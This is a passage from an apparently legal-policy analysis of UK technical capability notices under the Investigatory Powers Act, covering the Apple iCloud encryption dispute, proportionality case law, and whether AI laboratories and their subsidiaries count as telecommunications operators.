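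Now suppose the officials are quicker. On 10 May, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval, the Home Secretary gives the laboratory a notice that requires it to stay able to supply a named user's stored chats in readable form. The laboratory refers the notice for review on 17 May. It does not have to build anything for the government, but it cannot give up its keys on 1 June. It can still release new models, redesign the app and encrypt services that the notice does not cover.

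The review has to end by 12 November. If the last report arrives on 1 October, the Home Secretary has until 30 October to decide. In exceptional circumstances, the Home Secretary could take until 12 November without anyone's agreement, but would need the laboratory and a Judicial Commissioner to agree to a later date.

If the Home Secretary revokes the notice on the last day, the laboratory launches more than five months late. If the Home Secretary confirms it and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves, the laboratory cannot introduce the encryption as designed while the notice is in force. Even a narrow reading of section 253 would probably support this notice, since the laboratory holds the keys and would only have to keep them. The laboratory would have been no better off without asking for a review, because the notice would then have bound it from the start.

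In this example, four months' notice meant the Home Secretary could act while the laboratory still had readable chats. Without it, the government might have learned of the encryption only on 1 June, and would then have had to ask the laboratory to restore access instead of preserving it. The same steps would apply to a plan for confidential inference, which would stop the laboratory from reading live prompts as well.

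### Whether the powers amount to a veto

In July 2023, before the Bill reached Parliament, Apple argued in its response to the Home Office that the freeze would let the government get around existing oversight and block products "in secret" (reposted by the website Apple Must, 2023). Once the Bill was before Parliament, Apple warned that Britain could secretly veto new protections for users worldwide, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Warns UK Against Instituting 'Secret Veto' On Security Tech*. Apple added in its evidence to the Commons committee that the Home Secretary could do so before independent bodies had reviewed whether a notice was lawful.

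That last claim goes too far, because a Judicial Commissioner must approve a technical capability notice before the company receives it. But Apple has a point about timing. The Board does not examine the technical demands and costs until the review, after the freeze has started. A company with a strong case that a notice is unworkable could have its changes delayed for months before it wins.

techUK argued that the freeze and notification notices together could become a de facto power to "indefinitely veto" changes to products, in the UK and globally. Stuart McDonald, a Scottish National Party MP, put the same argument to the committee. When Tugendhat replied that a notification notice did not stop any updates, McDonald said the concern was about the notices in combination. Tugendhat answered that many of the powers had existed for a long time and that the government had not come across the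 problem McDonald described. But the freeze was new, so experience with the older powers was little evidence of what it would do.

The later 180-day limit makes it hard to argue that a single review could delay a change "indefinitely". The Home Secretary could prolong the delay by adding requirements to the notice, which the company could also refer for review, but a Judicial Commissioner would have to approve each addition. Only a confirmed notice could block a change permanently. Ministers already had that power under the 2016 Act, and the amendments make it easier to use in time.

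Ministers have been fairly open about wanting this result. Tugendhat told the committee that the government was only asking companies not to reduce its ability to protect citizens "until we have found a fix", but then said they should maintain it "into the future". Dan Jarvis, who had raised the industry's fear of a veto as Labour's shadow security minister in 2024, took the Regulations through the Commons as a minister in June 2025. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Draft Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices ...) Regulations 2025*, he said that private companies should not be able to "unilaterally remove" the use of investigatory powers by changing their technology. Whatever the procedure, a company that believes its users are safer when nobody else can read their data will see that as a veto.

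Academics and other experts warned the committee that the proposals would slow the release of security updates. Privacy International argued in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that notices could prevent updates altogether, or even require a company to leave a vulnerability unfixed or send out a false update. The 2018 Regulations mention neither of the last two demands, but the obligation to support equipment interference is broad enough that a minister might try to rely on it.

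The Home Office replied that security patches could not be a "relevant change" and that a notification notice gave ministers no veto. On this account, a company can fix a bug without telling the government first. But many engineers would consider end-to-end encryption a much larger improvement in security than most patches, and officials can require a company to warn them before introducing it, then freeze the change during a review.

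The Center for Data Innovation also expected the long list of reportable changes to make some companies postpone, and perhaps never attempt, improvements that were not urgent but would eventually matter for security. It described companies under review as in "purgatory", because a notice restricts them even though the Home Secretary may later revoke it.

The Home Office said that the notices regime had operated for decades "without a demonstrable impact on innovation". Outsiders cannot easily test this, since a company that dropped a feature because of a notice would not be allowed to say so. The statement also covers only the period before the freeze took effect. Apple's first claim is not evidence of the freeze's effects either, because Carmichael and colleagues date it to early 2025, a few months before the freeze began.

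## The notices given to Apple, 2025 to 2026

Apple's dispute with the Home Office concerns iCloud, where its customers store photos, files and device backups. The text of the notice is still secret, but public information about how iCloud works explains why one optional setting matters so much to investigators.

### Who holds the keys

Under the standard setting, Apple keeps the encryption keys to most iCloud data in its own data centres, so it can answer a warrant for a customer's photos with readable copies. With Advanced Data Protection on, only the customer's devices hold those keys, and Apple can supply the photos only in encrypted form. Apple also cannot restore access for a customer who gets locked out, so it requires customers to set up a recovery contact or recovery key before turning the feature on.

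| Data in iCloud | Who holds the keys with the feature off | Who holds the keys with the feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Saved passwords, health data | The customer | The customer |
| Device backups, files, photos, notes | Apple | The customer |
| Mail, contacts, calendars | Apple | Apple |

Apple says on its support page about the UK that 15 categories of data, such as those in the first row, are end-to-end encrypted by default. The feature changes only the middle row, but that row includes device backups, which can hold years of a person's data. Under the standard setting, a backup usually gives Apple a way to read the customer's iMessages, which it cannot read in transit.

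### The first notice and the withdrawal of the feature

The Washington Post first reported the notice on 7 February 2025. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025) summarises the newspaper as reporting that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice in January requiring a "blanket capability" to view fully encrypted material, with no known precedent in a major democracy. The newspaper cited a former White House security adviser and a consultant to the US government. The Times then reported that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the story, a detail that hurt the government's case 21 months later.

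Later in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK. Existing users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, because Apple does not have the keys to do it for them. Apple promised them time to do so but had still set no deadline by late November 2026, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. Apple still offers the feature in other countries.

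Apple has never said why it withdrew the feature. The Record points out that if a notice was the reason, the law would prevent Apple from saying so. The timing leaves little doubt that it was. The Washington Post had predicted that Apple would withdraw the feature and that this would not satisfy the British demand, which reportedly covered users in other countries.

### The ruling against total secrecy

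Apple brought a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal within weeks. The Home Secretary asked the Tribunal to keep secret the claim's existence, its subject and the names of the parties. On 5 March 2025 she also asked it not to list the coming hearing publicly. Singh and Johnson refused, writing that holding a hearing whose existence was secret would be "a truly extraordinary step". The public listing gave a case number and the judges' names but did not name the parties.

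The BBC and nine other media organisations, several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress guessed what the case was about and wrote to the Tribunal to argue for openness. None could attend the hearing on 14 March, because admitting them would have revealed what the Home Secretary wanted to keep secret. A barrister appointed to assist the Tribunal presented their arguments instead.

Singh and Johnson accepted that they could not substitute their own view of the risk to national security for the Home Secretary's, and had to accept hers unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. On 7 April they nevertheless rejected her case for secrecy. Their detailed reasons are in a private judgment, so outsiders do not know which flaw was decisive. In their public ruling, the judges named Apple and the subject of the claim but took no position on whether the press reports of a notice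 were true.

### American pressure and a narrower notice

By then the US government had taken Apple's side. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote in February 2025 that forcing Apple to open Americans' encrypted data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy and would create a weakness that hostile states could exploit. President Trump told The Spectator that he had told the British they could not do this, and compared it to something "you hear about with China". On the same day, the Prime Minister said in a broadcast exchange with Vice President Vance that Britain would not want to reach across to US citizens, "and we don't".

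The Prime Minister's assurance was compatible with a worldwide notice, since officials would still need a warrant for anyone's data. A data-sharing agreement already bars each country from intentionally targeting the other's citizens, according to *The Record*'s article "Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access". But a promise not to target Americans did not address Gabbard's objection, because a weakness in Apple's encryption would expose Americans to other governments and to criminals, whatever British officials did.

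In July, the Financial Times quoted an official in the UK's technology department who expected the Home Office to "back down". Gabbard announced on 19 August that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate for Apple to provide a 'back door'" to Americans' data. The British government did not confirm it.

Ten days later, Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reported a court document that described an order covering customers anywhere in the world. MacRumors, in *UK Still Demanding Global Access to iCloud User Data, Filings Suggest* (2025), took the documents to mean that the demand also went well beyond Advanced Data Protection. That seemed to contradict Gabbard, but the document may have described the notice as it stood before any deal. The Tribunal had also told the government in July to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, according to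 Privacy International. Assumed facts let judges hear legal argument in public as though certain facts were true, without either side admitting them. A description of the notice drawn up for that purpose is good evidence of what the parties were arguing about, but it is not an official admission.

The documents are still the most detailed public account of the first notice. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the notice covers the interception of communications and several categories of data in iCloud backups, and that it requires Apple to remove electronic protection where "reasonably practicable", a phrase that also appears in the 2018 Regulations. If the account is accurate, the Home Office may have copied the general obligation into the notice and left Apple to work out what it meant for data that Apple could not decrypt.

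On 1 October 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had given Apple a new order in early September, limited to British data. Accounts of the limit differ. Ars Technica's *UK once again demands backdoor to Apple's encrypted cloud storage* (2025) describes an order for British citizens' data, while Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, also relaying the Financial Times, describes one for UK users' data. A French student in London would fall only under the second description, and a British pensioner in Spain might fall only under the first. It is also unclear whether the order was a new notice or a changed version of the old one, and Keenan and Basri, two legal academics at University College London, leave both possibilities open.

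The Tribunal dismissed Apple's claim on 6 October because of "a change in circumstances". Computer Weekly reported that Apple and the Home Office had agreed to the dismissal. The separate claim by Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals continued, but the Tribunal refused to let them see the terms of any revised notice.

In February 2026, the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, decided a complaint from someone else who had asked the Home Office about the notice. The Commissioner ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it held the information, under an exemption for matters involving the security agencies. That exemption has no public interest test, so the decision did not depend on whether an answer would do harm.

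Apple filed a second claim with the Tribunal in July 2026, ten months after the reported second notice. Neither side has explained the gap. A company would normally ask for a review before suing, and a review can take 180 days, so that may account for part of the gap.

### The judgment of 19 November 2026

Both sides wanted the Tribunal to settle a question before the trial. The Home Secretary argued that merely confirming the notice would damage national security. If she was right, much of the trial would have to be held in private.

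The Tribunal had to hold the 17 September hearing in three parts. Anyone could attend the open part. The campaign groups had to leave for the private part, and Apple also had to leave for the closed part, in which the judges heard only from the government and the barrister assisting the Tribunal. Carmichael and the other judges issued a judgment for each part but published only one.

The Tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose anything that would prejudice national security. The judges could not weigh that harm against the public's interest in an open trial, so Apple could win only if confirmation would not harm national security. The judges also accepted, as their predecessors had in April 2025, that courts should usually defer to ministers' assessments of risk.

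The Tribunal deferred less this time because, in another case in 2025, the High Court found that the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had given it false evidence. Keenan and Basri explain that the High Court drew two lessons, which the Tribunal then applied to Apple's case. First, the respect that judges owe to a minister's assessment depends on their confidence in how officials prepared it. Second, a party that relies on "neither confirm nor deny" must tell the court about any arguable departure from the policy, including whether anyone authorised it.

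The Home Secretary's evidence was weak by that standard. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) sets out that evidence, citing the judgment. A Home Office witness said that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" any notice. Leak inquiries had identified no government source for the newspaper reports, but the witness gave no details of those inquiries. The Home Secretary produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done harm, although more than a year had passed.

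The judges concluded that the briefings had happened and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They inferred this from the newspapers' descriptions of their sources, because nobody testified to having briefed a journalist (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The inference is reasonable, because two newspapers had independently attributed their stories to officials, on a subject that few people in government could have known about, and the government offered no other explanation in public.

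Shortly before the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson wrote to the Tribunal that the UK government had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges treated that permission as another clear departure from the policy.

The judges decided that confirming the notice's existence would tell hostile states and criminals nothing useful. "Anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows", they wrote, noting that a person could get the answer by asking Google's chatbot. They then confirmed that the notice existed. According to Keenan and Basri, no court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

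The confirmation is narrow, and most of the story still depends on other sources.

| Claim | How it is known |
|---|---|
| The Home Secretary has given Apple a technical capability notice | Confirmed by the Tribunal |
| Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in the UK | Confirmed by Apple |
| Apple did so because of a notice | Inferred from the timing |
| The first notice dated from January 2025 and covered users worldwide | Press reports, including reports of court documents |
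| The government dropped its demand for Americans' data | Announced by US officials, never confirmed by Britain |
| A notice of September 2025 covers only British data | Press reports |

The judges agreed with the Home Secretary that publishing the whole notice and all the evidence would damage national security. They did not accept that every detail must therefore stay secret, and they will decide what to release once the two sides have exchanged evidence. They left the lawfulness of the notice to the full hearing, expected in the first half of 2027.

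The reasoning also depends on unusual facts. If a company's notice had never leaked, the company could not point to official briefings or a public dispute with the White House, and the Home Secretary would have a much stronger argument for secrecy.

### The government's case

The Home Office wants access to encrypted iCloud data to fight terrorism and child abuse, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK tribunal to hold 2026 hearing on challenges to secret order* (2025). Police forces have long complained that end-to-end encryption hampers such investigations. When Advanced Data Protection is on, Apple cannot search its servers for known images of abuse, so any check would have to happen on the customer's device before encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and abandoned it in 2022 after critics objected.

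After the November judgment, a government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise officers to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that "the online world is no different". The spokesperson said that privacy is crucial but should not endanger the British public, and that Apple has already helped the police and intelligence agencies for years. The spokesperson also said that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, rather than "the boardrooms of technology companies".

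The last point is the strongest. By releasing a software feature, Apple changed what British investigators could obtain, without a vote or a court order. People who dislike the Home Secretary's decision might still prefer that she make it rather than Apple. The comparison with a house search is weaker, because householders do not have to leave a spare key with the builder in case the police need it. Apple's supporters object to what every other customer must give up to make a search of one suspect's account possible. Few of them object to a judge approving the search itself.

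### Can ministers regulate the security that a company offers?

Apple's second claim has five grounds. Stanciuc reports that the Tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public. One concerns whether section 253 applies to interception outside the UK. This question may matter even if the current notice covers only British users, since their data can be on servers abroad. The other concerns whether ministers can use the section to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

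Apple has not published its argument on this second ground, but it probably relies on the British courts' presumption that Parliament does not intend to override basic rights unless it uses clear words. Section 253 concerns the ability to help with warrants. It does not state that the Home Secretary may decide which security features the public can buy. Apple can argue that such a large power needed a plain statement, which Members of Parliament would have noticed and debated.

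The government can reply that Parliament did use plain words. Section 253 gives the removal of electronic protection as an example of what regulations may require, so Members of Parliament knew that the power would affect encryption. On this view, a notice leaves the company free to design its service as it likes, provided that it can still act on a warrant.

The text favours the government, for the reasons given earlier about "provide" and "removal". But the presumption gives Apple a real chance, because a power to decrypt one suspect's files need not include a power to stop a company from giving up its keys. If the Tribunal accepted that distinction, ministers could still make a company use keys it held, but could no longer stop it from moving to end-to-end encryption. A freeze on changes during a review would only delay the move. If the government wins on this point, the main remaining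 protection for such features will be the requirement that each notice be proportionate.

### Proportionality and *Podchasov v Russia*

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere with them for purposes such as national security and the prevention of crime, but only if the interference has a proper legal basis and is "necessary in a democratic society". According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, Apple argues that the notice it received interferes with Convention rights more than the notice's aim requires.

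British judges usually assess proportionality using four questions that the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat* (2013). Judges ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected.

Nobody doubts the importance of stopping terrorism and child abuse. It is fairly easy to show that readable backups help, although a careful criminal can encrypt files with other software before uploading them. Martin recalls a 2018 essay in which technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew that the state had a means of access. If they are right, readable backups will keep producing evidence despite the publicity.

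The question about alternatives is harder. Investigators can hack a suspect's phone under an equipment interference warrant, which doesn't weaken anyone else's encryption. The same GCHQ officials disliked this because an agency that relies on hacking has a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of having them fixed. Hacking also takes time and skill, and it fails if the phone is missing or destroyed, while a backup in iCloud survives. The Tribunal might hear much of the evidence about alternatives in secret, since the agencies will not want to reveal which phones they can break into.

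Apple's best authority on the balance of benefit and harm is *Podchasov v Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. In 2017, Russia's Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to supply information needed to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. The six had used Telegram's optional "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted. Telegram refused, arguing that it could not comply without creating a weakness that affected all users. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, challenged the order in the Russian courts and lost.

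The European Court unanimously found a breach of Article 8. It accepted that Telegram could not open six people's secret chats without weakening encryption for all users, including people who posed no threat. It said encryption protects people from hackers and identity thieves as well as from states, and held that a duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate.

The case clearly resembles Apple's. In both, the state wants data about a few suspects, and the company holds no keys and can supply the data only by changing the service for other people. But the British government could distinguish the two in several ways. Russian law also made companies store the contents of everyone's communications for up to six months, and gave the security services direct access to them without adequate safeguards. In Britain, a minister and a Judicial Commissioner must approve each notice and, normally,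 each interception warrant. The Court's final conclusion also considered storage, access and decryption together, so a British judge could treat the finding on encryption as one part of a judgment on an abusive system. However, the Court had already called the decryption duty disproportionate in its own right. Its reason was technical, and judicial approval does not make a weakness in encryption less dangerous.

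The government can also argue that Apple did not have to weaken anything, because it could stop offering the feature in Britain, as it did. That left new customers there with the protection that every Apple customer had until December 2022, and it may seem odd to call that level of security a breach of human rights. Apple would answer that Article 8 restrains the state, so a state that orders a company to remove a security feature must justify the order, even if the company was free never to offer the feature.

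*Podchasov* does not bind the Tribunal. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires British courts to take the European Court's decisions into account, and they normally follow a clear and settled line of them, but one judgment about Russia is not yet such a line. *Podchasov* would have carried most weight against the reported worldwide notice, which would have affected hundreds of millions of people with no connection to Britain. The outcome is uncertain for a notice that covers only British users, has a judge's approval and leaves Apple the option of withdrawing the feature.

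### Whether withdrawing a feature counts as compliance

Reporters have disagreed about whether Apple complied with the order by withdrawing Advanced Data Protection from the UK. Computer Weekly wrote that Apple withdrew it "rather than comply", while Martin thought that Apple had "effectively complied".

Martin is probably right about new British customers. They have the standard setting, so Apple holds the keys to their photos and backups and can act on a warrant.

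Apple still cannot read the data of British customers who turned the feature on before February 2025 and have left it on. If the notice covers all British users, Apple complies fully only when those customers switch the feature off or lose their accounts, which may be why it told them that they would have to choose. The absence of a deadline suggests that the Home Office has agreed to wait, that the notice allows a long period for this step, or that Apple is holding out until the trial, but outsiders cannot confirm any of these explanations. The withdrawal also could not have satisfied a worldwide notice, because customers in France and the United States kept the feature.

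The episode shows that threatening to withdraw a feature puts little pressure on the Home Office. When Apple withdrew its feature, investigators gained a source of readable data from new accounts, and British customers lost its protection. Apple lost little, since the feature is free and optional and people kept buying iPhones. A company whose only product is an encrypted messenger would have to leave the country to do the same.

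The withdrawal helped Apple in one way, because the public could see from it that something had happened while Apple could not lawfully explain what.

Apple reportedly won its one large concession, the narrowing of the notice to British data, after the US government intervened. Senior British figures told the Financial Times in October 2025 that Washington was no longer pressing them to rescind the order. If so, US pressure ended once Americans' data was safe and did not restore the feature for people in Britain. Bernard Keenan suggested to Computer Weekly at the time that the two sides might have reached a mutually acceptable arrangement, and that Apple might have doubted its chances against the narrower order. Apple's return to the Tribunal nine months later makes a lasting settlement look less likely.

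Few companies could have got as far as Apple did. News of its notice leaked to the press without Apple having to arrange it, the US president was willing to complain on its behalf, and it had enough money to bring the same case twice. A smaller company whose notice did not leak would have to negotiate alone, and could not tell its customers why a feature had disappeared.

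## Which AI companies can be given a notice and made to comply

Apple runs email, messaging and storage services, so it is plainly a telecommunications operator, the kind of company that can receive a technical capability notice. An AI laboratory is less clearly one. The Act's definition does not mention AI and the code's chapter on definitions has no AI example, so whether a laboratory qualifies depends on how one reads the definition's wording. A laboratory that qualifies may also be abroad, where a British court can enforce only some notices.

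### Who is a telecommunications operator

The definition is in section 261, in the part of the Act headed *Miscellaneous and general provisions*. A company is a telecommunications operator if it does any one of these things:

- offers or provides a telecommunications service to people in the UK
- controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK, or that someone controls from the UK
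- controls or provides a telecommunication system abroad that another person uses to offer or provide a telecommunications service to people in the UK

Each version of the definition requires a link to the UK, but the company can be based anywhere. The definition relies on the terms "communication", "system" and "service", all of which the Act defines broadly.

In the Act, a communication includes "data of any description" and signals that pass "between a person and a thing or between things", not only messages between people. A question typed into a laboratory's chatbot is therefore a communication, even if no human reads it, and so is the answer. The same applies to an automatic request that one company's software sends to another company's model.

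A telecommunication system is one that exists "for the purpose of facilitating the transmission of communications" by electrical or electromagnetic means, and it includes the equipment that forms part of it. The purpose matters because almost every electrical device moves signals. A dishwasher's control board sends signals to its pump, but the dishwasher exists to wash dishes. The servers that receive prompts and return answers exist, at least partly, to transmit communications. The chips that do a model's arithmetic are harder to classify because they exist to compute but would be useless if nothing carried data to and from them.

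A telecommunications service gives people access to a telecommunication system and the means to use it. The system can belong to someone else, so webmail qualifies even if the company offering it owns no cables. Section 261(12) extends the term to any service that includes "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" that pass, or may pass, over such a system.

A chatbot fits this extension well because it drafts users' emails, summarises messages they paste in and stores their past conversations. A draft counts even if the user never sends it, because the Act covers communications that "may be transmitted". The *Notices regime code of practice* lists web-based email, messaging apps and cloud services as covered, and describes the definitions as "intentionally broad" so that they stay relevant to new technologies.

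A laboratory could object that this reading is too broad, since an online thesaurus also helps people to create communications. The code gives this objection some support, because it says a website provider is an operator "only insofar as" it provides a telecommunications service, which implies that running a website is not enough by itself. But the code's examples suggest that officials don't require much more. An online marketplace may qualify because it provides a connection to a website or app, and the code treats a car hire company as providing a telecommunications service through its online booking form. A chatbot that stores months of conversations is a much stronger case than a booking form. A court might reject the car hire example, since the code cannot widen the Act, but section 261(12) would still cover the chatbot.

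The word "service" limits who counts as an operator. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights, and a student in Leeds runs the model on her own computer to help her write emails. The laboratory does nothing further for her and never receives her prompts. It may be an operator because of its other products, but her use of the model hardly makes it one.

### Companies behind the service

Section 19 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added the last item on the list, about systems abroad. For example, a laboratory in California might rent servers in Virginia from a data centre company and use them to run a chatbot for people in Britain. The laboratory would already have been an operator before the amendment, but the data centre company would have had a good argument that it was not one, because its customer and all its equipment were in the United States. The company is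 now an operator if its servers count as a telecommunication system, because the laboratory uses them to serve people in the UK.

The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the amendment as a step taken "out of an abundance of caution", because companies increasingly deliver their services through several entities around the world. According to the notes, it was meant to cover large companies "in their totality", not to bring additional companies within scope.

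The technology industry read the clause differently. techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* said the clause would broaden the law to cover more of a company's entities. techUK requested changes to the Bill, objecting that the definition would take in additional companies, and warned that the proposals as a whole would worsen conflicts between British and foreign law.

The Act's wording supports techUK's reading. It covers a system that "another person" uses, without requiring the two companies to belong to the same group. The Home Office may have had only corporate groups in mind, but its notes are not part of the Act and Parliament did not endorse them. A court could consult them for background but would be unlikely to add a restriction that the Act lacks. Several companies often provide one AI product, so the company that trains the model, the one that owns the data centre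 and the one that sells the app could now all be operators.

### Five AI businesses

An operator that serves no more than 10,000 persons is exempt from all obligations except those about communications data. Regulation 4(3) of *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* applies this limit to the company rather than to each product, so a company with one popular service loses the exemption for everything else it runs.

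| Business | Is the company an operator? | Does it pass the 10,000-person threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with UK users | Almost certainly | Yes, if the chatbot is well known |
| Model sold only through a programming interface | Probably | Depends on whether its customers' users count |
| Assistant built into email | Yes | Yes, for any large email service |
| Internal research cluster controlled from London | Arguably | Not because of the cluster |
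| UK office that serves nobody | Yes, if read literally | Not if the office is a separate company |

A company that offers a public chatbot in the UK provides a service to people there, and section 261(12) covers what the service does. The users only have to be in the country, so a French tourist who opens the chatbot in London counts. A laboratory that blocked users in the UK could still be an operator if another company used its servers to reach them.

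Many laboratories sell access to their models through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests automatically. If some customers are British businesses, the laboratory provides a service to persons in the UK. If the only relevant customer is a French travel company whose app has British users, the laboratory may not serve anyone in the UK directly. It is still likely to be an operator under the 2024 amendment, because the travel company uses the laboratory's system to serve people there.

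The Regulations do not make clear whether a laboratory serves its business customers or the people who use those customers' apps, and the threshold depends on which it is. This uncertainty does not help a laboratory that also runs a popular chatbot, because the chatbot already disqualifies it from the exemption.

A company that supplies an AI model can receive a technical capability notice even when its customer cannot. For example, the exclusion for financial services protects a bank whose only telecommunications service is a chatbot for account holders, but it does not protect the laboratory that supplies the model, because the laboratory does not provide banking.

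An email company is an operator whether or not it uses AI. Adding an assistant that drafts replies and sorts the inbox brings more of its business within "creation" and "management". If the company buys the model from a laboratory, the laboratory is probably an operator too.

Under the code, when several operators contribute to a service, the obligations go to the one that can carry them out and for which they are necessary and proportionate. That would usually be the email company, which already stores the messages. But if only the laboratory kept a record of what customers asked the assistant, officials would have a reason to approach the laboratory. If they needed both companies, one might have to tell the other about the notice, which requires the Home Secretary's permission.

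**A research cluster** is the hardest case. A company might have several thousand specialised chips in Finland that it uses only for its own experiments and that its engineers in London operate remotely. No member of the public sends the cluster anything. But a company can be an operator just by controlling a telecommunication system from the UK, even if it provides no service to anyone. The Act also defines a "private telecommunication system", so Parliament clearly had closed networks in mind.

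The company would argue that the cluster exists to train models, and that moving data between the chips is only a means to that end. The Home Secretary could reply that the cluster contains a network that only carries data between machines, and that signals "between things" are communications. This seems right about the network, but it does not make every chip and storage drive attached to the network part of the telecommunication system, just as a laptop does not become part of the telephone system when its owner makes a call on it. The Act's definition of a system includes "the apparatus comprised in" it, but does not specify where a system ends.

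Controlling a cluster is also different from using it. A researcher in London who submits an experiment is only using the cluster, while the engineers who configure the machines, decide which jobs run and can shut everything down control it. If those engineers are in California, a cluster in Finland is not controlled from the UK, no matter how many people in London use it.

A cluster with a few hundred users does not take its owner over the threshold. But if the same company also runs a public chatbot, it is not exempt. A group that keeps its research cluster in a separate company might preserve the exemption for that company. Even if a company is not exempt, a notice must specify the services or systems it applies to, so the Home Secretary would have to justify including the cluster.

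Read literally, the definition of a telecommunications operator includes a company whose London office houses researchers and has no customers, because the company controls the network that carries its staff's emails and calls. The same reading would include nearly every employer in Britain, and a court might resist that result. But the code already extends the term to hotels and airport lounges that provide internet access as a sideline, so officials do not limit it to communications businesses.

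The answer makes little practical difference. The Home Secretary could at most require a company with 200 staff and no users to be able to supply communications data, such as records of which numbers its staff had called. Officials are unlikely to want that from a company that rarely receives requests for data.

This assumes the office belongs to a separate British company. If it is a branch, it has no legal existence of its own, so the operator would be the whole laboratory, and its services would include any chatbot with millions of users.

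### Whether a subsidiary provides its parent's service

Google DeepMind's British company is DeepMind Technologies Limited. If the law treated it as the provider of Google's Gemini chatbot, it would be an operator with millions of users. Otherwise, it is probably an operator only because of the systems it controls in or from the UK, and it is probably exempt.

English law treats each company in a group as a separate person, even when one owns all of another, so a subsidiary does not provide a service merely because its parent does. The 2024 amendments follow the same approach by referring to the company that serves British users as "another person" and allowing a notice to one company about another's capability. Parliament would hardly have needed either change if a group counted as a single operator.

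The Home Secretary would do better to rely on what the subsidiary does than on who owns it. Two companies can provide a service together. If the British company kept the chatbot's servers running, or if users' contracts named it as the provider, a court could easily find that it provided the service. Developing a model that another company deploys is further from providing a service. DeepMind's accounts record sales of research to other Alphabet companies, which suggests that it develops models rather than provides the service.

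A British company that sells subscriptions to its American parent's chatbot could be an operator even if the parent runs every server, because the definition covers a company that "offers" a telecommunications service. The exemption, however, depends on how many people the company "provides" a service to, and does not mention offering. On a literal reading, a subsidiary that offered the chatbot to a million people but provided it to none would be an operator and still be exempt. A court might reject that reading and decide that a company provides what it sells. OpenAI's British subsidiary, which builds OpenAI's commercial business in the UK, could face that argument.

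The exemption still holds when one company is given a notice about another's capability, because regulation 4(3) applies to whichever company would have to carry out the obligations. If DeepMind Technologies is exempt, a notice could not require it to support interception, even to secure Google's capability.

Some of the surrounding wording is also poorly suited to that power. When the Home Secretary varies a notice under section 256, the change must be necessary for the capability of the company that holds the notice. The section on renewal likewise refers only to the operator's own capability. The Regulations, as Parliament approved them in 2018, describe their obligations in the same terms. A subsidiary could therefore argue that the Regulations contain no obligations suited to a notice about its parent, or that such a notice must end after two years. Even if the second argument succeeded,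 the Home Secretary could give the subsidiary a new notice.

### Giving a notice to a company abroad

Google in the United States is much easier to classify than its British research company because it provides email and a chatbot to people in the UK. Section 253(8) allows the Home Secretary to give a technical capability notice to a company abroad and to require it to act abroad.

A laboratory could not avoid a notice by closing its London office. Under section 255, officials can send the notice electronically or take it to the company's principal office in the UK. If the company has no such office, they can take it to any place in the UK where it "carries on business or conducts activities". The company can also nominate a UK address. Under the code, officials and the company should agree during the consultation who will receive the notice and in what form. If they cannot agree, officials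 choose a senior executive.

In Apple's case, the notice probably went to the American parent. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) names the claimant as Apple Inc, the group's parent company. Carmichael and colleagues use "Apple" as shorthand for that claimant, and Martin quotes their finding that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". The Home Office therefore seems willing to deal directly with a foreign parent company. It would have little reason to go through a British research subsidiary if the parent controlled the relevant servers.

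The law of a foreign company's home country may forbid what the notice requires. American law, for example, restricts what companies may disclose about their users. Under the code, officials must take such restrictions into account when deciding whether a step abroad is reasonably practicable, and must work with the company to find a way to comply that avoids the conflict. The company should raise the problem during the consultation. If the two sides find no solution, the Act does not automatically excuse the company from the notice.

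### Making the company obey

A company abroad has the same duty to comply with a notice as one in the UK, but courts can do less to enforce it. The Home Secretary can seek an injunction against a UK company whatever the notice concerns. Section 255(10) and (11) allow an injunction against a company abroad only if the notice relates to targeted or bulk interception, or to the targeted obtaining of communications data. This excludes notices that relate to equipment interference or the bulk acquisition of communications data.

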